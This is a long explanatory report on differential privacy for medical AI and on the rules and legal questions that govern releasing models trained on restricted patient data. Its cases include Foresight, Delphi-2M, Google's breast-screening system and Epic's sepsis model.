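Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, used this method on chest X-rays with C = 4, batches of about 128 images and a δ of 0.000006. The noise is the same size whatever the batch size, so averaging over more records reduces its effect. Small datasets also need more noise, because each batch is a larger share of the data and so each step uses more of the privacy budget.

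### Protecting a patient takes more than protecting a record

Most medical studies apply the guarantee to each image or record, but patients often have several. If a patient contributes k records, a budget of ε for each becomes a budget of up to kε for the patient. With three X-rays at ε = 1, the cap on membership inference at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 2.7% to 20%. One of the collections that Knolle and colleagues audited has 360,159 mammograms from 19,429 women, an average of more than 18 each. A budget of 1 per mammogram therefore guarantees the average woman in it almost no protection.

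The allowance δ grows even faster. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy in language models that look up documents, gives the example of a system with ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 for each document. For someone with two documents, δ comes to about 2.2, which is meaningless because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1.

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. When Knolle and colleagues attacked models trained with differential privacy, most results stayed within the per-record limit, even though many patients had several records. At ε = 1, however, the results for some patients exceeded it. They concluded that protecting everyone requires a per-patient guarantee.

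Developers can provide a per-person privacy guarantee by keeping only a few records from each person and calculating the privacy budget for those records as a group. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) recommends analysing the particular method directly, because converting a per-record guarantee with a general formula usually overstates the risk. Either way, developers need to know which records belong to the same person, and for some public collections nobody outside the source hospital knows this.

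### The cost in accuracy

For *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch on three public collections: 1.3 million scans of many kinds, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of the liver. They scored the classification models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions, and the models that outlined organs and tumours by how well their outlines overlapped with the correct ones.

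| Task | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting scans into 165 classes | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Finding skin lesions that need prompt treatment | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Outlining the liver | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% |
| Outlining liver tumours | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% |

With a privacy budget of ε = 1, the model trained on the largest collection kept 90% of its score, while those trained on smaller collections lost most of theirs. The tumour model was still useless at ε = 8. At the extremely large budgets in the last column, the models kept almost all of their scores.

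Later studies reduced the cost by starting from a model that someone had already trained on other images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared three starting models on 110,525 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, PadChest. The scores are AUROCs, as percentages:

| Starting model trained on | No privacy | ε about 8 | ε about 2 to 3.5 | ε about 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with labels (ImageNet) | 88.8 | 76.6 | 74.9 | 74.5 |
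| Images without labels (DINOv3) | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 90.0 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs by a privacy budget of about 8, and lowering the budget to 1 reduces accuracy by only about two more points. A developer who can accept the loss at 8 has little reason to stop at that budget.

The best starting model was trained on 213,921 Boston X-rays without differential privacy, so the privacy budget covers the Spanish patients but not the Boston ones. Ziller and colleagues refused to start from a model trained on medical images for this reason. Cyffers complains more broadly that researchers do most of the training on public data so that they can report a small ε for the rest. Credentialed researchers can already access the Boston collection, so the extra exposure may be slight in this case. It would matter more if a hospital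 started from a model trained on its own confidential scans.

Some of the accuracy loss may be avoidable. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues kept the privately trained model fixed and fitted a new final layer, the ImageNet version's score at ε = 1 rose from 74.5 to 82.5. The model's earlier layers contained useful information about the X-rays that the original final layer had not fully used. The team has not yet determined how much refitting would reduce privacy.

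Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* and found that the loss of performance varied widely. In one study of CT scans, the AUROC fell only from 99.7% to 99.3% at ε = 8. In a study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 43% at ε = 3. For one set of tabular records, the AUROC fell from 98% to 92% at ε = 10 and to 70% at ε = 1. One model tested on X-rays from other hospitals lost almost no performance at any ε between 1 and 10, perhaps because the added noise stopped it from learning features specific to the hospitals that supplied its training data.

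Small differences in accuracy in this literature deserve little weight. In one study of tissue slides, accuracy was higher at ε = 2.9 than at the weaker privacy setting of ε = 10, probably by chance. Many studies also omit δ or test only one privacy budget. Mohammadi and colleagues describe ε values of 5 to 10 as strong privacy, which is hard to reconcile with how little ε = 8 guarantees.

### Who loses the most accuracy

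Private training is likely to reduce accuracy most for rare cases. Early in training, a model tends to be wrong about unusual patients, so their records produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. If only a few patients share a pattern, the added noise can also outweigh their clipped gradients. The tumour scores above fit this explanation, since a tumour takes up a tiny part of each scan.

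There is little direct evidence on minority groups. The published version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, identifies only five studies that examine fairness, and only three of them test several privacy budgets. The results depend on the task. In a study of speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups more than others, but certain model designs reduced the differences. Almost none of the studies used methods to make the model fairer, and most looked at one characteristic at a time, so they don't show how private training affects combined groups such as older women.

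Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records, so privacy protection may reduce the model's accuracy most for the patients who most need that protection. A developer should report accuracy for each group at the privacy budget used, because an average loss of two points could conceal a much larger loss for a few patients.

### Is a very loose budget worth having?

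Ziller and colleagues think the usual privacy guarantee is stricter than most patients need. An attacker who tests whether a scan was in the training data must already have the scan, so they consider it more important to stop an attacker from rebuilding scans they have never seen. They tested this kind of reconstruction with an attacker who runs the central server in a federated learning project and rigs the model to capture images. The attacker could rebuild nearly every image without differential privacy, but none when it was applied with a privacy budget of a billion.

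"Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging" concludes that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, but warns that this does not justify choosing any privacy budget (ε). With ε at 10^15, the attack still rebuilt 39% of the liver scans almost perfectly. The comparison with training without differential privacy also overstates the method's benefit, because the attacker had set the batch size to one. With a realistic batch of 3,328 images from the largest collection, the attacker could rebuild less than 5% of them even without differential privacy.

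Some theory supports loose privacy budgets. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) considers an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing one. The paper measures the budget by ρ, a quantity related to ε, with ρ of about 1 corresponding roughly to ε = 8. For broad classes of data, it proves that accurate reconstruction is impossible while ρ is much smaller than the number of independent values in the record. It also gives an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is much larger than that number.

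This supports privacy budgets well above the usual ones, but not a budget of a billion. A colour photograph of 600 by 450 pixels has 810,000 values, far fewer than a billion, and ρ and ε are almost equal at such large budgets. The relevant number is even smaller if the images resemble one another, as chest X-rays do. The only evidence that Ziller and colleagues' largest budgets are safe is therefore that the attacks they tried failed.

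Critics object that such budgets provide differential privacy in name only. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, points out that at ε = 20 the definition limits the probability of a result only if that probability would be below about two in a billion without the patient's data. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the method's inventors, who warn that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". It also acknowledges that the US Census Bureau found some real protection at larger budgets.

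Cyffers replies that the alternatives are worse, because other methods rarely have any proof behind them, and with a large ε people at least know how much is unproven. Cyffers also argues that the same ε protects a complicated secret better than a simple one. For example, if a survey asks which of 3,790 emoji a person prefers and sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one, then at an ε of about 9.3 the survey records the true answer 75% of the time.

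The example is also an argument against relying on loose privacy budgets in medicine, because the same budget would let the true answer to a yes-or-no question through 99.99% of the time. Whether someone has HIV and whether they were in a cancer clinic's training data are both yes-or-no questions. A budget that stops an attacker from reconstructing a scan may do nothing to hide either fact. Developers should use a loose budget where it doesn't reduce accuracy, but having one is not a good enough reason to publish a model's weights if being in its training data reveals a disease.

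### Checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

Models trained without differential privacy may still be safe to release, but someone has to check them. In a secure research environment, output checkers do this, and they are used to inspecting tables and charts. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of checking models. The review came out of GRAIMatter, a British project that drew up guidance on releasing them. The project's researchers had interviewed staff at 14 British environments and six elsewhere, and found that none had mature procedures for models.

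The first check is what kind of model it is, because some contain patients' records outright:

| Type of model | What the saved file contains |
|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours, which compares a new patient with the most similar earlier ones | The training records themselves |
| Support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of patients | The training records that fix the boundary |
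| Logistic regression | One weight for each item in the record |
| Neural network | Weights, and often settings and other details left over from training |

A researcher may export a support vector machine without realising that it includes patients' data. Anyone who opens the file can then read the records without needing to attack the model. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues want tighter control of the first two types, and suggest that models based on decision trees may also be riskier than more complex ones.

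For other models, the checkers can run the attacks an outsider might try, such as membership inference and attribute inference. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues propose withholding perhaps 10% of the records from the researcher, so that the checkers can compare the model's behaviour on records it was and was not trained on. SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit from the same line of work, automates much of this. One part warns researchers about risky settings as they build a model, and another runs a set of attacks on the finished model and reports the results.

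Such tests are much better than reading the file, but passing them shows only that those attacks failed. An average result can also miss a few highly exposed patients, so the report should give results for individual patients. A dishonest researcher is harder to stop, because a large model file can hide thousands of records and the checkers would not know where to look.

Whatever the tests show, the environment's staff and the data controller (the organisation legally responsible for the data) decide how much risk is acceptable. Under European and British law, they must first judge whether the model contains only anonymous information. If it may still contain personal data, they need safeguards, and possibly a contract that says who is responsible after the model leaves the environment. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues warn that without one, responsibility for a later breach may be unclear.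 There was still no agreed technical standard in 2025, when the US National Institutes of Health asked the public, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which methods effectively limit leakage from generative models.

Anyone checking whether a release is safe also needs to consider what other data and models are available. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, consider a hospital that publishes X-rays without names but restricts the written reports. An attacker who has obtained a set of reports tries to match them to the images with a publicly available model. When the attacker narrowed the search by the patients' sex and age band and the angle of the X-ray, 68 of the 100 most confident matches were correct. When the search covered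 the whole collection of 123,100 studies, this fell to 37. Private training does not prevent this, because the model can match images and reports it was never trained on.

### Synthetic health data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Developers fit a generator to patients' records, then draw as many artificial patients from it as they like. The generator may be a neural network or a simple statistical model of how often each diagnosis occurs and which ones occur together. A good generator preserves the averages, the common diagnoses and the stronger links between them. Researchers can use the artificial records to write and test code while they wait for access to the real data.

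Synthetic records can still expose real patients. Some image generators, for example, produce near-copies of real scans. Developers often check for this by measuring how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one. Cyffers considers such measures no protection, because they can miss leaks and give false reassurance.

The more reliable method is to train the generator with differential privacy. The developers can then publish any number of artificial records without weakening the privacy guarantee. They still have to decide whether the guarantee should protect each record or each person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends protecting each person when people contribute more than one image.

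Differential privacy also makes it impossible to preserve the rarest cases faithfully. Suppose only one patient has a certain diagnosis code, and the generator has no other source for it. Without that patient, the code could never appear in the artificial data. By the definition, the chance that it appears with the patient included is then at most δ, perhaps 1 in 100,000. If k patients have the code, the limit becomes

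δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the rare code has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing if five patients have it, and at most a 13% chance if ten do. Giving the generator a public list of codes would let it produce the rare code, but the real patients could have only a weak influence on how often it did. Unusual combinations of common diagnoses disappear for the same reason. A generator without differential privacy can keep rare cases, but it may be copying the records of the patients who have them.

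Accuracy can also fall substantially for common cases. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Chin-Cheong and colleagues, who generated artificial health records and tested how well they worked for a classification task. The AUROC was 80.0% without privacy protection, 67.8% at ε = 10 and 66.1% at ε = 1. For artificial heart scans, a standard measure of the difference from real images rose from 15.4 without privacy protection to 26.8 at ε = 10. Another method, PATE, trains several models on separate groups of patients and adds noise to their votes. According to the published review, it has sometimes produced more useful synthetic data than DP-SGD at small ε.

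A good score on one task does not show that other findings from a synthetic dataset will hold in real patients. A generator can weaken a real link between a drug and a side effect, or create a false one, and a researcher who has only the artificial records cannot tell. Generating a million artificial patients from a thousand real ones makes the results look more precise without adding any information about patients.

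Synthetic data are a poor substitute for the original records for checking a published result. An outsider can use them to confirm that the code runs and to look for mistakes in the method, but cannot expect to reproduce the published figures. If a finding from synthetic data matters for patients, someone with access to the original records should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

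## Who allows models trained on restricted patient data to be released?

The organisation that holds the patient data usually decides, by contract, what researchers may do with a model trained on them, and the main holders have different rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers share a generative model only with one another. UK Biobank allows wider release if the model cannot reproduce or imitate participants' records, and two British research environments do not allow any trained model to be released. Data protection law also applies, but it sets no numerical limit on how much a released model may leak.

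### The rules in force

NIH's rule for the genomic data it gives only to approved users is in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). The British rules are in UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, and a policy from the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which links long-running population studies to other records about their participants. PhysioNet and Stanford University have each released the weights of clinical models under credentialed access.

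| Data holder | What may happen to a trained model | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, controlled-access genomic data | Researchers may share a generative model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes | March 2025, until NIH issues new guidance |
| UK Biobank | Researchers may license it to others unless it can reproduce, generate or stand in for participants' records, and must return the parameters | August 2026 |
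| Genomics England | It may not leave; outside models may come in after review | June 2026, under review |
| UK LLC | It may not leave, and outside models may not come in | May 2026, under review |
| PhysioNet (Clinical-T5) | Credentialed users may download the weights | 2023 release |
| Stanford (CLMBR-T) | Credentialed users may download the weights | 2023 release |

NIH classes a generative model's weights as a "data derivative", so the ban on sharing the data also covers the model, even if no one has shown that it leaks patient data. A team that wants to keep its model can apply to renew the project. The NIH notice mentions only generative models, so a simple risk score is governed by the general wording of the data use agreement.

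In its May 2025 consultation, NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share such models. It does not appear to have issued that guidance. The draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would require controlled access for 11 kinds of data, from genomes to facial images, but it has no rule for models trained on them. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH (2026) has since compiled them. In its response, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. NIH appears not to have issued a final policy by December 2026, so the March 2025 restriction still stands.

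The draft does discuss a similar problem in genetics, that of imputation servers, which fill in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel of other people's genomes. Outsiders send in data and get results without seeing those genomes, much as they would use a model through an online interface. NIH does not currently let researchers build their own servers from its controlled data, but it asked for views on allowing this if the server resists known attacks, meets NIH security standards, and is funded or run by a federal agency. NIH could in principle treat generative models the same way, which would let outsiders test a model without holding its weights.

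Under UK Biobank's rule, researchers may give a trained model to third parties unless it can retrieve participants' data, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic), or otherwise substitute for the data. Researchers judge this themselves, and the rule prescribes no test. Since the leaks of April 2026, a permitted model may also have to wait for UK Biobank's new output checks before it can leave the platform. Researchers own the software and architecture and may license them as they like, but they must return the parameters. UK Biobank can then offer these to other approved researchers, so a second team can study the trained model even if the public cannot.

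Genomics England lets researchers train models inside its environment and take out test results, but it will not approve a project that aims to export the model. UK LLC bars export "under any circumstances". It also bans imports, but expects to relax that ban as the risks become clearer. Researchers who want to add an AI model to a project UK LLC has already approved need new ethics approval, which in practice means a new application.

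The two gated releases protect patients in different ways. Clinical-T5 is a family of language models trained on the notes in MIMIC, and PhysioNet offers it under much the same conditions as the notes. Anyone who can download the model can also get the notes, so releasing it to them adds very little risk. CLMBR-T was trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, most of which its users cannot get. Those patients' privacy depends on the agreement that users sign and on how little the model has memorised.

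### Is a model personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Only anonymous data fall outside the law. Once the European Health Data Space's export rules apply in 2029, a model that counts as personal data will have to stay inside the Health Data Space's secure environments.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores none, because its weights record relationships between fragments of words rather than facts about individuals. On that view, the law covers what goes into the model and what comes out, but not the model itself. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter line in its Opinion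 28/2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must decide case by case, considering every means of extraction that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can take into account the results of attacks such as membership inference.

The Board's approach fits the evidence on memorisation better, since some models have reproduced patients' records and others have revealed almost nothing. But the Board's term "insignificant" does not set a numerical threshold. The law protects each person, so a good average result would not be enough if the model exposed a few patients almost completely.

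A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice complicates this further. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from people affected by the failure of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not always personal data and may fall outside data protection law for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. The authority held the key to the codes, so it still had to treat the comments as personal data and tell the commenters who would receive them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar recipient-by-recipient test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

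By the same reasoning, a model's weights could be personal data for the hospital that trained it but not for a university abroad. That would make it easier to share the weights with a few named recipients. It would help much less with public release, because recipients would then include relatives, employers and others who already know something about a patient.

US law is no clearer. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a hospital that has removed identifiers from its data must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that evidence of a model reproducing patients' information could call a hospital's claim to have no such knowledge into question, although how the requirement applies to models is uncertain. If they are right, a hospital takes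 on a legal risk by testing its model for leaks. They also note that the EU's AI Act sets no thresholds for memorisation or membership inference.

### Foresight

A model may create legal problems even if it never leaks patient data, because the people who trained it may not have had permission to use that data. The dispute over Foresight in England is mostly about permission.

Foresight predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. An earlier version used data from 1.5 million patients at one London hospital, according to the project's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025).

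The data included records that family doctors (GPs) had supplied for research on COVID-19. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that when the project was publicised in May 2025, the doctors' joint IT committee said nobody had told it about this use. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. The Royal College of General Practitioners wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond their agreed scope (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project on 29 May while its data protection officer reviewed it.

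NHS England defends the project by pointing out that the records were de-identified, that only approved researchers could use them, and that the model stays in the secure environment. The companies that supplied the computing power could not see the data or the model. King's College London stressed that both remained under NHS control. NHS England also argues that a model of the whole population can learn about minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss.

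The approval process is harder to defend. Baroness Merron (2025), a health minister, told the House of Lords in *Medical Records* that in 2020 the NHS's data body made an umbrella agreement with a group of universities for research on COVID-19 and heart disease. Independent advisers reviewed that agreement several times, but not the individual projects under it. An oversight committee run by the programme, which included an NHS representative, approved those. The researchers therefore seem to have followed the process the NHS gave them, but it let them train a generative model on a whole country's records without independent advice on whether that fitted the original purpose.

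The campaign group medConfidential goes further in its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It argues that the training data were personal data because codes had replaced the names but all of a patient's events remained linked. For example, it says the dates would almost certainly identify a woman who has given birth three or more times. The group offers no count to support this, but ICO guidance treats coded data of this kind as personal. medConfidential also reports that NHS England's independent advisory group did not support most of the other projects awaiting a start under the same agreement when it first looked at them.

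The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through the same critic, medConfidential. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found NHS England, not Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), legally responsible for the data. The group also reports that the ICO found a failure to follow NHS England's rules but accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The investigation report does not seem to be public, and the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it.

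Foresight was still paused in the autumn of 2026. In an August preprint quoted by medConfidential, its developers said they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and run a first evaluation, but had not asked to export even the summary results before they lost access. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential says that nobody has since submitted the project for approval. Outsiders therefore cannot test the model, and have no checked results for judging the claims made at its launch.

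The pause came mainly because doctors had supplied the records for one purpose and objected to their use for another. Perfect results on every privacy test would not have resolved that objection. No one has reported extracting a patient's record from Foresight, though few people could try.

### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M does much the same job as Foresight, but its training data came from volunteers who had agreed to health research. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), it models the course of more than 1,000 diseases. Shmatko and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and then tested it, with its parameters unchanged, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. They also used it to generate artificial health histories, which they found good enough to train other models.

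UK Biobank's rule lets the model's developers publish its code and architecture and license them to anyone. They must return the trained weights to UK Biobank, and other approved researchers can then request them. Because the model can generate synthetic participant-level records, it fails the test for wider release, so on a plain reading the developers may not post the weights for anyone to download. The rule does not settle whether they may publish a fixed file of synthetic histories.

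*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of what a disease-trajectory model of this kind has learned internally, is an example of a cautious release. Its public materials are limited to source code, templates, data layouts, analyses of the model, and summary figures screened for privacy. Outsiders can use these to check the method, but they need UK Biobank's approval to repeat the work.

On the evidence so far, UK Biobank's rule is probably stricter than Delphi-2M's risk requires. Delphi-2M has only about 2 million weights, and Stibbe and colleagues found very little leakage from a 50-million-weight model trained on coded records. The two models were trained on different data, so this does not prove that Delphi-2M is safe, but the same tests would show whether it is. The developers have no reason under the rule to run those tests, because a generative model fails however little it has memorised.

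### How well the rules follow the risk

The rules mostly depend on who holds the data, although the measured risk depends on the type of model, its size, the training data and what an attacker already knows. None of the four written rules makes an allowance for a model that was trained with differential privacy or has withstood a set of attacks.

UK Biobank's policy comes closest, because it depends on what the model can do. But it does not cover membership inference, which works even on diagnostic models that cannot generate anything. This omission matters less at UK Biobank than it would elsewhere, since being in a study of the general population reveals little about a person's health.

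At Genomics England it would reveal much more. Many of its participants have cancer or a rare disease, and models tend to memorise unusual patients. A ban on export is therefore easier to justify there than at UK LLC, whose participants mostly come from general population studies. Both bans also treat small models like large ones. A logistic regression can consist of a few dozen numbers, which researchers routinely print in their papers, but neither rule defines a trained model clearly enough to establish whether those numbers could be exported.

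Tonekaboni and colleagues find the same mismatch in the law. In one of their examples, a public image generator produces a near-copy of a patient's brain scan without a name. In another, a hospital's note-writing tool inserts one patient's name and phone number into another patient's record. The law may treat the two alike once it classes both outputs as personal data, although the first would harm the patient only if someone could link the scan to them. Tonekaboni and colleagues propose rating a leak by how much an attacker needs to know beforehand and how much the model then reveals. They want the amount of testing and oversight to depend on the model and where people will use it.

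There is still a reasonable case for starting with a ban on release, because nobody can recall weights once they are released, and the secure environments that the GRAIMatter researchers surveyed had no mature procedures for checking models. That case gets weaker as tools such as SACRO-ML improve, and it has never applied to very simple models that a checker can read in full.

### What the bans cost

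A ban on export still allows some checking. If the developers publish their code, a second team can apply for access, retrain the model in the same environment and see whether the result holds. The main drawback is the delay. Andrew Morris, the director of HDR UK, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* inquiry (2026) that getting access to health data takes from 18 months to three years. HDR UK promotes data research and was involved in Foresight, so he has an interest in faster access. But a committee member had just described waits of up to 18 months in her own research group, which is half of a typical three-year grant. Morris said that the Mayo Clinic in the United States, by contrast, had cut the wait from 18 months to 18 hours.

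When trained weights can't be released, the larger loss is conceptual reproducibility. The Danish test of Delphi-2M required running the same trained weights on another country's records, which Genomics England's or UK LLC's rules would have prevented. Researchers were able to run similar tests of CLMBR-T on records from a children's hospital in Toronto without sending any Stanford patient's data there.

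medConfidential does not think that models need to leave. It argues that researchers can do all the safety testing inside the secure environment and export what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This works well when the aim is a finding that doctors can read and apply. It works badly when the model is itself the product, as with a sepsis alert, which has to run on the records of patients elsewhere. An environment that holds only English records also cannot show how a model performs in Denmark.

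UK LLC's ban on importing models is the hardest to defend on privacy grounds. A model trained elsewhere contains no data from UK LLC's participants when it arrives, and UK LLC could keep the model and check any results before releasing them. An imported file might carry malicious code, or its licence might forbid the use, but Genomics England addresses these risks by reviewing each model. Under the current rules, no one can test a model from either organisation in the other's environment.

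NIH's deletion rule has a different drawback. If someone questions a published result after the project has closed, the model behind it may no longer exist. Deletion reduces the number of stray copies, which matters because many institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted their UK Biobank data. But NIH could get the same benefit by having researchers return the weights to the archive before deleting their own copies, as UK Biobank requires. Other approved users could then examine the original model.

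## How can a result be checked when the data or the model stays secret?

An outsider who can run a secret model can measure how well it works on new patients without seeing its weights or training data. It is much harder to find out whether the developers' own performance figure was correct, or why the model fails. Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model on their own patients because it was already in their record systems, but outside researchers had no way to run Google's system for reading mammograms.

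### What companies and hospitals protect

A company that sells a clinical model usually keeps its training code and weights private, because a rival who had them could offer the same product without paying to develop it. Hospitals also have a financial reason to protect their data. Their staff may spend years correcting records and linking scans to later diagnoses, and the hospital can then charge companies to use the resulting dataset or take a share of the income from a model built on it.

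Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs (2022) explain in *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* that patents give models weak protection and data none, because US Supreme Court decisions have made a wide range of abstract ideas and natural laws unpatentable. Developers therefore rely mainly on secrecy, which is incomplete protection because a rival who can query a model can train an imitation on its answers.

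The best argument for secrecy is that it helps developers recover the cost of testing. If anyone can copy a model, its developer cannot charge much for it. Harish and colleagues expect such a developer to still do the cheap work, such as building a model from a hospital's own records and trying it on old data. But a prospective trial, or testing at many hospitals, is much harder to justify when competitors would benefit for free. Hospitals need those expensive tests before they can rely on a model.

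Supporters of open-source models reply that a model costs far less to develop than a drug. A late-stage drug trial costs $20 million on average. For a model, hospitals already collect the data while treating patients, and a new model can run silently in the background while doctors work as usual. Some clinical scores are already free for anyone to use, including APACHE II, which scores how ill intensive-care patients are, and the Charlson index, which scores patients' other illnesses. With an open model, more people can look for faults, and each hospital can adjust the weights to suit its own patients. A free alternative also forces commercial developers to offer more for their price.

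Giving code away does not fund its upkeep, however. At NYU Langone Health, an upgrade to the record software changed the inputs to a model, and staff could fix the problem at once only because a monitoring system had flagged it. Another NYU model, which predicted death within two months, was wrong about some lung cancer patients because a new drug, pembrolizumab, had come into use after the model was trained. Commercial licences usually include the software and services needed to run a model, which is a good reason to pay a company. But the company does not need to keep the model secret, because it could charge for installing and monitoring an open one.

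Epic is only one company and cannot settle the question, but its record does not fit the argument for exclusivity very well. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its first sepsis model, but health systems and universities did much of the published testing. Epic tested the second version itself at three sites, and Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two people at the company as their source for the results. Even if exclusivity helped fund a better product, it did not fund much public evidence.

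Secrecy also lets a vendor choose which results to publish. *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* (Tan, Hatef and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that promoted a score for predicting chronic disease by citing its success among people with the highest 10% and lowest 10% of scores. The company did not report how well the score worked for the other 80%.

### Google's breast-screening system

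In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They compared the system's readings with the decisions radiologists had made at the time, for 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the United States. The system's rate of false alarms was 1.2 percentage points lower than the radiologists' in the UK and 5.7 points lower in the US, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 and 9.4 points lower. A version trained only on British images still did better than the American radiologists on American images.

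The team did not release the training code, saying that it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. Other researchers could apply for the British images, but Google's licence for the American ones covered only the study.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in the same journal in October 2020 with *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They listed settings missing from the description of the system's three neural networks. The original paper also left out how the team had randomly altered the training images, a standard step that can change a model's accuracy considerably. They argued that nobody could repeat the training without these details, even with the same images. They did not accept internal tools as an excuse, because free software can package code to run elsewhere.

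McKinney and colleagues replied that much of the underlying software was already public, and they published an addendum with more detail about the training. They still did not release the model, partly because they saw a risk of people using diagnostic software without regulatory oversight.

The addendum addressed part of the complaint. A team that obtained the British images could now try to build a similar system, which would test whether the method works. But if the rebuilt system were less accurate, nobody could tell whether the original figures were wrong or the team had done something differently. Outsiders could not attempt even this with the American images. The critics were mainly asking for technical reproducibility. The paper had done more than most for conceptual reproducibility by testing a model in a second country, but only Google's team could run that test.

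Google does not appear to have released the weights or the training code since. In November 2022 it licensed the technology to iCAD, which makes software for reading mammograms, and it has worked with Imperial College London on a study with NHS screening centres. Such a study can provide good evidence of how the model performs on new patients, but the developer is still involved in the testing.

### Epic's sepsis model

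The Michigan researchers could test Epic's first sepsis model without the company's help because their hospital already received the scores. Their study appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021 and covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The team counted a patient as flagged if any score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

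The AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and the practical results were worse than that gap suggests. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 cases of sepsis (67%). Of the patients whose sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

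Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before they turn the alerts on. Choosing a different threshold could have reduced either the false alarms or the missed cases, but it could not have raised the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Epic also said that administrators at its customers could see the model's formula and inputs. That matters more for checking, because a hospital that can see the formula can look for suspect inputs such as antibiotic orders, while researchers without access to a customer's system cannot.

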